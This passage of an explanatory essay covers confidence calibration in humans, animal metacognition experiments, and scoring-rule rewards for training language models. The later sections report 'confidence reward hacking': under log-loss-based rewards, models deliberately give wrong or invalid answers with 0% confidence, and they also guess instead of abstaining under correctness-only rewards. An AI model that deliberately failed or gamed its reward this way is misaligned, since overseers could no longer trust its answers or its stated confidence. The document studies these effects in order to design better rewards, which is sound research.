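| 1 (very low) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 (low) | 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 (high) | 2/3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 4 (very high) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Many people would naturally rate a guess 1. But the program treated a 1 as certainty of being wrong, and someone guessing between two images is right half the time, so people could score better just by avoiding that rating. A person who was right 75% of the time and always answered 3 would average 0.81, even though their ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

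Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive improvement*, objected that the instructions for the confidence scale didn't match the reward, and that the initial session carried no reward, so people may just have tried harder later. They ran a similar experiment with rewards throughout and matching instructions, and found moderate evidence that training did not improve metacognitive performance. Carpenter and colleagues' control group can't settle the matter, because its members never learned how the program scored confidence. Carpenter and colleagues also ran simulations, but these covered a general rise in confidence, not a better understanding of when to use each rating.

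In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran two experiments with 518 people in total and told about half of them after each answer whether it was right. The feedback improved calibration and reduced people's bias towards one of the two responses, but it did not improve discrimination, even after seven days of training.

Practice can also make people's confidence more accurate without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people underestimated their performance by 14.5 points on average before the task and by 6.3 points afterwards. The bias shrank significantly both in the group that received feedback and in the group that didn't. If everyone in a study received feedback, researchers could easily credit it with the whole improvement.

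The evidence that feedback improves people's calibration is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves their discrimination. But adults come to these experiments with decades of practice at judging how sure they are, so a few hours of feedback may add little. Laboratory animals have much more to learn, since they have to learn from reward even what a confidence response does.

### Letting an animal decline a test

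An animal can't state its confidence as a percentage, so researchers give it an "uncertain" or opt-out response alongside the possible answers. Opting out ends the trial and, depending on the experiment, brings a small but certain reward, an easier question or just the next trial. An animal that knows when it is likely to be wrong should decline difficult trials more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it can't decline. If it declined at random, its accuracy would be the same on both.

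A dolphin was the first animal to pass a test of this kind, in a 1995 experiment that *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) analyses. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin pressed the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it often mistook for the higher tone.

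Hampton gives three explanations that don't require the dolphin to know anything about its own mind. It may have learned that tones in a certain range rarely led to a reward. It may have hesitated on difficult trials and learned that hesitation was a bad sign. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because neither of the others attracted it strongly, which Hampton calls response competition. He calls mechanisms like these public, and those that depend on privileged access private.

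In Hampton's 2001 experiment, monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out from others after a delay. When the delay ended, but before the test pictures appeared, they could take the test or decline it. A right answer earned a favourite reward, while declining guaranteed a less attractive one. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than when they chose to take it.

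The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned to avoid particular ones. They chose whether to take the test before they saw the options, so they had nothing to hesitate over and no answer competing with the choice to decline. On some trials, Hampton showed no picture at the start, leaving the monkeys with nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays.

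Hampton could think of one remaining public explanation. A monkey might sense from its posture or general arousal whether it was paying attention, and decline the test when it wasn't. But this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture was what made the monkey attentive. He considers introspection the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he reached it by eliminating the alternatives he could think of.

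In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), monkeys bet tokens, which they could later exchange for food, on answers they had already given. A large bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a small bet always won one. A large bet therefore earned more on average only when the chance of being right was above two thirds. The monkeys made more large bets after right answers than after wrong ones, although they received no feedback before betting.

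Monkeys that had learned to bet on perceptual tasks bet sensibly from the start when Kornell and colleagues gave them a new perceptual task and then a memory task. Memorizing which stimuli led to large rewards would not have helped, because the stimuli were new. Hampton points out, however, that the monkeys had taken longer over wrong answers and bet less on them. A rule such as "bet small after a slow answer" would work on both kinds of task. The animal produces its response time itself, but an observer could also measure it and use it as a cue.

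### Withholding reward after each answer

Even an animal that learned to decline trials for the wrong reasons needs some way to find out which trials go badly. In most experiments, it finds out from a reward or a timeout after every answer. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, tried to remove this information by withholding all feedback until the end of a block of trials. The animal could then see how the block had gone overall, but not which answers had earned a reward. People and one of the two monkeys still declined trials adaptively. Smith and colleagues concluded that their decisions did not depend on feedback or on the history of reward within the task.

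In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues combined this method with changes of task. People and monkeys worked through a series of tasks that shared few cues, again with summary feedback after each block. The feedback also came in a different order from the trials, so a monkey couldn't match the last reward to its last answer. The researchers argued that the monkeys must be monitoring their own decisions, because reward could no longer teach them to avoid particular stimuli.

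### A learner without self-monitoring

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, disputed this with a simulation. His model learns through simple reinforcement, in which reward strengthens or weakens the link between a stimulus and a response. It has no component that monitors decisions, yet it reproduced the main findings of Couchman and colleagues and several others that researchers had thought such a model couldn't explain.

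A minimal learner shows how this is possible. For each combination of stimulus and response, it stores one number $V$, the payoff it expects. After each trial, it moves that number a small step towards the payoff $r$ it actually received, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

It then favors the response with the highest number. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs 2 because it brings a long timeout, and declining is worth 0. The stored numbers will settle near these averages:

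| Chance of a right answer to this stimulus | Stored payoff for answering | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.40 | Answer |
| 60% | −0.20 | Decline |
| 50% | −0.50 | Decline |

The learner declines the difficult trials although it has stored only a record of past payoffs, much like the model that used only its success rates on capitals and bishops.

A learner can be more accurate on the trials it chooses to take than on the ones it has to take, even if it doesn't monitor its own knowledge. Suppose it must say whether a pattern is sparse or dense, and its perception is slightly noisy. A sparse pattern will sometimes look close to the border between the two, and on those trials the learner is more likely both to be wrong and to decline. An observer who knows only the true density can't predict which of several identical patterns the learner will decline, because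 the observer doesn't know how each one looked to the learner. The learner's choices therefore depend on private information, even though it is only responding to what it sees.

Deferred feedback slows this kind of learning but needn't prevent it. Suppose the learner credits every response in a block of four with the average payoff for that block. Answers to difficult stimuli lower the average of every block they appear in, so over many blocks the payoff the learner stores for them falls below the payoff for declining. The difference is a quarter as large as with immediate feedback, so the learner needs more trials to detect it, but the order of the feedback doesn't matter. Immediate transfer to a new task is harder to explain this way, unless some cue, such as response time, means the same thing in both tasks.

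### What a good fit can prove

*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) replies that researchers have read far too much into simulations like Le Pelley's. Its example is a monkey that classified boxes of lit pixels as sparse or dense, at 60 levels of density. The monkey could decline a trial, which only moved it on to the next one. Over about 3,000 trials, it declined mostly near the border between sparse and dense.

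They fitted two models to this behaviour, each with two adjustable numbers. In the reinforcement model, past errors weaken the monkey's tendency to answer, and it declines when that tendency falls below a threshold. In the self-monitoring model, the monkey sets one boundary on each side of the border and declines when its impression of the density falls between them. The reinforcement model's predictions differed from the monkey's actual response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and the self-monitoring model's by 1.4.

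Smith, Zakrzewski and Church then fitted the self-monitoring model to the reinforcement model's predictions, and the two differed by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. They concluded that the models are two mathematical descriptions of the same curve, and that a good fit for either is not evidence about what happens in the monkey's mind. Yet they report that editors and reviewers had rejected the self-monitoring explanation because a reinforcement model fit the data.

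They are right that a simulation can't show how a monkey solves a task. But it can show that a pattern of behaviour is weak evidence for self-monitoring, by producing the same pattern without it. This undermines conclusions drawn from the curve alone, but not experiments in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church also argue that self-monitoring is the simpler explanation. In some of these tasks, people and monkeys produce nearly identical curves, and people attribute their opt-outs to a conscious feeling of uncertainty. A single state of uncertainty could explain what animals do in tests of perception, memory and foraging, whereas reinforcement theorists have had to propose a different cue each time an experiment ruled out the last one. This argument has some force, but the comparison with people is weaker evidence than it seems, because people's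 feelings of uncertainty depend heavily on cues, and a monkey that resembles them may be using cues as well.

### What the response depends on

An animal could use both reinforcement learning and self-monitoring, though the debate can make them look like alternatives. Hampton suggests that a private signal may control behaviour by the same rules as a light or a tone. If the minimal learner receives the strength of its current memory as an input, instead of the identity of a picture, reward will teach it to decline tests when the memory is weak. It will then decline a test on a picture that it saw for the first time in that trial and has forgotten, and a test for which it was shown no picture to remember.

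What information the animal learned to use therefore matters more than whether it learned from reward. In *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys*, Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) ran a series of experiments to test what information monkeys use. The monkeys could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. They chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether from natural variation or because the experimenters had weakened it.

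Basile and colleagues found no support for six other explanations, including response competition, learned responses to the monkeys' own behaviour, a general habit of searching, and cues from posture, but they found limited evidence that the monkeys also responded to how easily a memory came to mind. They concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a signal to seek information. A critic could accept this and still say that the monkeys had learned by reinforcement.

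Brown reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*. Her monkeys transferred the decline response between kinds of test, and in the last experiment they declined difficult memory tests more often, before the tests appeared. She regards this as provisional evidence that monkeys may use a general private cue such as uncertainty.

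Most researchers in the field now accept that monkeys can monitor some of their memories. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, 2025) describes the evidence for rhesus macaques as strong. Hampton (2019) went further than he had ten years earlier, writing that some of this behaviour appears to depend on introspection of private states. The evidence for pigeons is much weaker. Since pigeons learn readily from reward, their poor results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning isn't enough to pass every test. But Iwasaki (2019) suspected that the usual tests overload pigeons' working memory, and found that when the task relied on long-term memory instead, some pigeons asked for hints according to what they knew.

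### Controls for a test of self-knowledge

Out of this dispute came four main controls. Each removes certain explanations and leaves others possible.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Example | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stimuli or a new task | The animal has learned which stimuli pay badly | Kornell and colleagues moved monkeys from perceptual tasks to a memory task | A cue that accompanies difficulty in every task, such as a slow response |
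| A choice before the test appears | The animal is reacting to its hesitation over the options, or no option attracts it | Hampton offered the choice at the end of the delay | Signs of difficulty during study or the delay |
| Delayed feedback | Reward after each answer has taught the animal which stimuli to avoid | Smith and colleagues gave feedback only after a block of trials | Slower learning from the results of whole blocks, or from earlier training |
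| A direct change to memory | The animal is using something that usually accompanies a good memory | Hampton left out the picture or lengthened the delay | A visible sign of the change, such as the missing picture |

No single control is sufficient, and Hampton's 2001 experiment is persuasive largely because it combined three. Changing the animal's memory is especially useful because the experimenter then knows what the animal can remember without having to infer it from the animal's answers. Ideally, the experimenter would change the memory without changing anything the animal can see.

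Researchers can also test animals that have had no chance to learn the task. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys made a single decision after a person appeared to hide food. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search there. Those whose view was blocked tended to look first from a spot where they could check both hiding places. Learning during the experiment can't explain this difference. But a monkey could follow the rule "look first if something blocked the view" without consulting its memory, and a person watching the monkey could follow the same rule.

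These controls test what information an animal uses, but an animal can pass them even if that information is sometimes misleading. Ferrigno (2019) looked for errors caused by misleading information and found that monkeys' confidence depends partly on conspicuous features of what they see, just as large print affects people's confidence in their memory.

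## What a reward for accurate confidence asks a model to learn

Researchers had to design behavioural experiments to find out what information a monkey was using. With a language model, we can start by calculating which behaviour earns the most reward, because developers write the reward as a formula.

### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Under a correctness-only reward, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it answers "I don't know". It does better by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this holds whatever the model believes about which answer is right.

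Evaluations of finished models also tend to give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones and found only one that gave any, and it gave very little. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them and got only 20.8% of the full set wrong.

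One remedy is to give partial credit for declining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores some threshold $t$ between them. If $t$ is 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Evaluators can create the same incentive by scoring "I don't know" as 0 and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, or 3 points when $t$ is 0.75.

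Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tested a safeguard, having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the question, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

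### Scoring a stated probability

A single threshold tests only whether a model's confidence is above or below one value, so developers use a scoring rule to reward a precise number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than the one it actually assigns. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability lowers the expected score.

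Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and loses points equal to the gap between its confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it reports 70% confidence, it loses 0.3 when right and 0.7 when wrong, for an average of 0.42. If it reports 100%, it loses nothing when right and 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

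The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, squares the gap. The same model now loses 0.21 on average by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. In general, if $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the chance of being right, the average loss is:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't reduce $p(1-p)$ by changing its stated confidence. It can reduce $(q-p)^2$ to zero, but only by stating $p$.

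### Adding the two rewards

Damani and colleagues subtract this loss from the correctness-only reward. Writing $c$ for the outcome, the combined reward is:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer gets 0.51, and a wrong one gets −0.09.

Their theorem has two parts: for any given answer, the model earns most by stating the true chance that it is right, and among answers with honest confidence, it earns most with the likeliest one. Both follow from the average reward. The correctness term contributes $p$ on average, and subtracting the average Brier loss leaves:

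$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

When the model states its confidence honestly, $(q-p)^2$ is zero and its average reward is $p^2$, which increases with the chance of being right. If Canberra has a 70% chance of being right and Sydney has 20%, the average reward is 0.49 for answering Canberra and 0.04 for Sydney.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. An honest model's average score would be $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.21 for Canberra, −0.16 for Sydney and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued its training with only the Brier score. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

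Developers can also prevent this by training the confidence separately from the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed. The model couldn't improve its reward by giving worse answers, because the training didn't change how the model answered.

### When a wrong answer earns more

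Log loss is another strictly proper rule. The model receives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, both zero or negative. Adding a point for correctness keeps a model from gaining by deliberately answering wrongly under the Brier score, but not under log loss. The table gives the average reward for a model that states its confidence honestly. In the top row, the model deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence.

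| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and double Brier score | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a model that has an even chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19 if it tries and 0 if it deliberately fails. Trying gets the higher reward only when the chance of being right is above about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same problem when the chance is below 50%. A model can always lower its chance of being right by sometimes answering with nonsense, so to avoid encouraging this, the average reward must never fall as that chance rises.

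*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploit confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had already produced it in an artificial task. Their model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and unknown odds, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When the reward combined correctness with log loss, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. When the reward combined correctness with the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34% of them right. But Damani and colleagues saw no hacking when they used log loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

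Tan and colleagues found it on ordinary questions too. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two passages per question, sometimes including ones the model needed. Its accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
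| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Under both flawed rewards, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions, where deliberate failure is rewarded most. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this kind of selective hacking if overall accuracy still rises during training.

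But an incentive to fail doesn't always lead to failure, and nobody can yet predict when it will. The same two rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed it on the original HotpotQA. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy was 32% with the correctness-only reward and 27% with log loss, although a model so unlikely to be right would have earned more by giving up.

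A reward rules out hacking if it is proper and, at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The combined reward meets this condition because both answers earn 0 at 0% confidence. The double Brier score doesn't, because the right answer earns −1 there and the wrong one earns 0. Log loss can meet the condition if developers reduce its weight to about 0.19 and don't let the model state a confidence below about 0.5%. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking at that weight.

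Accuracy mostly held up with the rewards that met the condition, but removing the incentive to fail didn't guarantee that training would go well. A hybrid of the Brier score and log loss met the condition, yet accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems was only 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

### The combined reward as an average of thresholds

The combined reward and the threshold for saying "I don't know" turn out to be closely related. Suppose that each question comes with a threshold $t$ chosen at random between 0 and 1, and that the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence is at least $t$. Otherwise it declines and scores $t$. Averaging over all thresholds gives:

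$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[c-(q-c)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the combined reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using a rescaled score that matches the combined reward exactly. A model that reports 70% confidence is in effect answering at every threshold up to 70% and declining at every higher one.

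When Wu and colleagues trained a model with a random threshold written into each question, it refused too often even when the threshold was zero, and its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. They had more success when they had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over thresholds.

Developers can also give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan and colleagues prove that every such weighting produces a reward without an incentive to fail, and that every reward of this kind comes from some weighting, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. If every threshold has some weight, honest confidence is the only optimum, but the rewards still differ in how heavily they punish overstatement compared with understatement. In experiments on three small models, harsher penalties for overstatement generally left the models less overconfident. The formula describes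 a perfectly trained model, and real models fall short of that in ways that depend on the reward.

### Perfect calibration from the topic alone

According to the theorem, a model should report the chance that its answer is right, but that chance depends on what information one considers. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has given it. A probability such as 70% makes sense only for someone with limited information or limited ability to use it.

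Bani-Harouni and colleagues define the target as the probability that the model is right, given its internal knowledge. They prove that the best possible behaviour under their reward is perfectly calibrated, but a model can be perfectly calibrated without behaving optimally under that reward.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the probability of the event given some information, which can be any information or none at all.

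Suppose half of a model's questions are about history, where it gets 80% right, and half are about law, where it gets 40% right. It could state its confidence in three ways:

- It could always say 60%, its overall accuracy.
- It could say 80% for history and 40% for law.
- It could use an internal signal, such as how strongly it recalls the answer. In history, the signal picks out two thirds of the answers, of which 95% are right, and leaves a third, of which 50% are right. In law, it picks out a third, of which 70% are right, and leaves two thirds, of which 25% are right. The model states these percentages.

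| Basis for confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier loss | Average combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.360 |
| Topic | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Topic and internal signal | 0 | 0.84 | 0.155 | 0.445 |

The Brier losses come from averaging $p(1-p)$ over the groups. With topic alone, the loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for history and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for law, for an average of 0.20. The internal signal reduces the loss to 0.115 for history and 0.195 for law.

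The three methods are equally well calibrated, but they don't earn the same reward. A model that relies on the topic earns 0.045 less per question than one that also uses the internal signal. Ideal training would teach a model to use both.

### What the reward pays for

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate the part of the Brier score that measures calibration from the part that depends on information. If we group answers by stated confidence, with $w_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$, $q_k$ for the confidence stated there, $a_k$ for the share that are right and $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, then:

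$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, which is zero for all three methods. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.24 for all three. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains that uncertainty is the score of a judge who always gives the overall rate, like the model that always gives 60%. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between the groups. It is 0 when the model always gives 60%, 0.04 when it uses the topic, and 0.085 when it adds the internal signal. Resolution therefore accounts for the whole difference between the methods.

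Substituting this into the combined reward gives an average of:

$$\bar a^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{reliability}$$

A model can therefore raise its reward by answering more accurately, correcting its percentages, or finding information that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting percentages is the easiest to do afterwards. Zhu and Ebert point out in their notes on weather forecasting that a statistical correction can in principle fix reliability but can't improve resolution. The quiz player who rescaled two confidence levels improved only reliability.

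Bröcker extended Murphy's result to every proper score and proved that a better-informed forecaster never has lower resolution. Here, one forecaster is better informed than another if it could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the other's forecasts from its own, with added randomness if necessary. For example, someone who knows both the topic and the strength of a memory could imitate someone who knows only the topic, but not vice versa.

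The average score depends only on how often each forecast occurs with each outcome, not on where the information behind the forecast came from. Suppose the wording of the questions happened to divide them into the same four groups as the internal signal, perhaps because the model does well on modern wars and poorly on medieval treaties. A model that based its forecasts on the wording would score the same 0.445 without using any information about its own memory. Learning to use the internal signal as well would not raise its score.

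In practice, the overlap will often be partial. Suppose the model can identify the subfield from the wording. In history, it gets 90% right in subfields that contain two thirds of the questions and 60% in the rest. In law, it gets 50% right in subfields that contain a third of the questions and 35% in the rest. If it uses these rates as its confidence, its Brier loss is 0.1875. An internal signal that captured everything relevant about the subfield would still reduce the loss to 0.155, but the gain would be about 0.033 instead of 0.045. Each further cue the model picks up from the question could shrink the gain again.

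Self-knowledge raises a model's reward only to the extent that it adds information the model's other cues lack. Those cues are probably easier to learn. The topic, for example, is visible in the question, and what the model learns about a topic applies to thousands of answers. The extra reward from an internal signal is small compared with how much chance changes the reward on a single question. A model that says it is 80% confident receives 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

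Training may favor internal signals more than this calculation implies, because confidence based on the topic goes out of date during training, as in the example of the model that learns the capital of France, while a signal that tracks recall might not. Damani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that having to keep up with a changing model could help explain why confidence trained with their reward carries over to new kinds of question. But if success rates by topic change slowly, training could keep topic-based confidence up to date.

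Developers can give the model more reason to use something other than easy cues, such as a question's topic, by choosing questions for which those cues are useless. If they select history and law questions so that the model gets 60% of each right, knowing the topic won't improve its reward over always stating 60% confidence. To get a higher reward, the model has to use something that separates right answers from wrong ones within a topic, which might be an internal signal or a subtler cue in the wording.

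## How far training improves a model's confidence

When researchers train models with calibration rewards, they usually find a large improvement in calibration and a smaller, less reliable improvement in discrimination.

### The main experiment

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy with the correctness-only reward and another with the combined reward, which adds the Brier score. The training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Normally two of the paragraphs contain the facts needed to answer the question, but the researchers removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third.

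The copy trained with the combined reward wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it, then stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The other copy learned only to reason and answer, and the researchers asked for its confidence afterwards. They also tried to predict whether this copy's answers were right using its answer probability, a probe on its activations, and a classifier, which was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to judge answers from the question and the written solution.

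The main test used 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. Without further training, the models also took six other tests covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
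| Correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the model stated above 90% confidence in almost every answer, so its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little or no loss of accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with correctness-only training).

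The gain in discrimination is less impressive when the trained confidence is compared with the answer probability from the model trained only for correctness. The answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the trained confidence, though the difference is within the margin of error. The model trained only for correctness therefore already computed a quantity that separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. On the other tests, the trained confidence was clearly better.

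### A visible cue to failure

When the paragraph containing the answer is missing, the model is likely to answer wrongly, and it can notice the gap by reading. In one example, the model trained with the combined reward had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas after every paragraph that stated it had been removed. It answered "French" with 40% confidence, explaining that the text mentioned his French and Italian films but not his nationality. The model could make this sensible judgement from the text alone, without knowing what it remembers.

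On a separate set of 500 questions with paragraphs missing in the same proportions as in training, the AUROC was 0.80 instead of 0.69. We can estimate the AUROC a model would get by using only the cue of missing paragraphs. The model got 44% of these questions right. If it got 62% right when both paragraphs were present, as in the main test, it got about 36% right on the rest. A model that stated 62% confidence for every complete question and 36% for every incomplete one would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.62.

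The main test avoids this problem because no relevant paragraph is missing. But a model can still judge how clearly the text supports its answer, so even the 0.69 partly measures reading comprehension. Tests that provide no text better show whether a model can tell what it remembers.

### Results on other kinds of question

The averages for the other six tests combine very different results. The table shows Damani and colleagues' results for each test, from hardest for the model to easiest.

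| Test | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness-only reward | Calibration error, combined reward | AUROC, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (expert-written science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
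| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The researchers calculated the AUROC within each test before averaging, so a model couldn't have raised it just by recognising that it is better at arithmetic than at obscure facts. It must have learned to distinguish between questions in the same test, though it could still have done this using differences between topics.

The calibration errors suggest that the model didn't adjust its confidence enough to the difficulty of the test. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30 error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, most of the error must come from overconfidence. Calibration was best on TriviaQA, where accuracy was moderate. We would expect this pattern if the model had carried over a general level of confidence from its training questions, of which it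 got a little under half right.

On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness was highly confident about everything, and it appears better calibrated only because most of its answers happened to be right. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

Two other models went through the same HotpotQA training. OLMo-2-7B reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA, up from 0.51 with the correctness-only reward, and 0.65 on the other tests, up from 0.53. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.71 on the other tests.

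### Why the training might transfer

The trained model's confidence estimates carried over to new kinds of question better than the separate classifier's did. Besides the classifier's need to keep up with a changing model, Damani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Writing about its uncertainty may help the model reflect on its answer. The same model also produces both the answer and the confidence estimate, so it can use the internal representations behind the answer to estimate its confidence.

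When the trained model was told to skip the discussion of its uncertainty, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other tests. Adding a discussion to the model trained only for correctness reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tests. Writing about uncertainty therefore helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward.

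In another experiment, the researchers took the model already trained for correctness and used the Brier score to train only its discussion and confidence. Calibration error fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 elsewhere. This model could also draw on its own internal representations, so access to them is evidently not enough. The result fits the idea that confidence benefits from being trained while the model's answers are still changing, but the researchers also suggest that a model trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point.

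*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports that explanation. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model already produces. If the model gives its confidence as 95% nearly every time, training has few examples of 30% to reward, even on questions where 30% would be right. Adding a supervised step before reinforcement learning, to give the model a better initial spread of confidence, improved calibration and discrimination for five training methods without reducing accuracy.

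### When another group trained the same model

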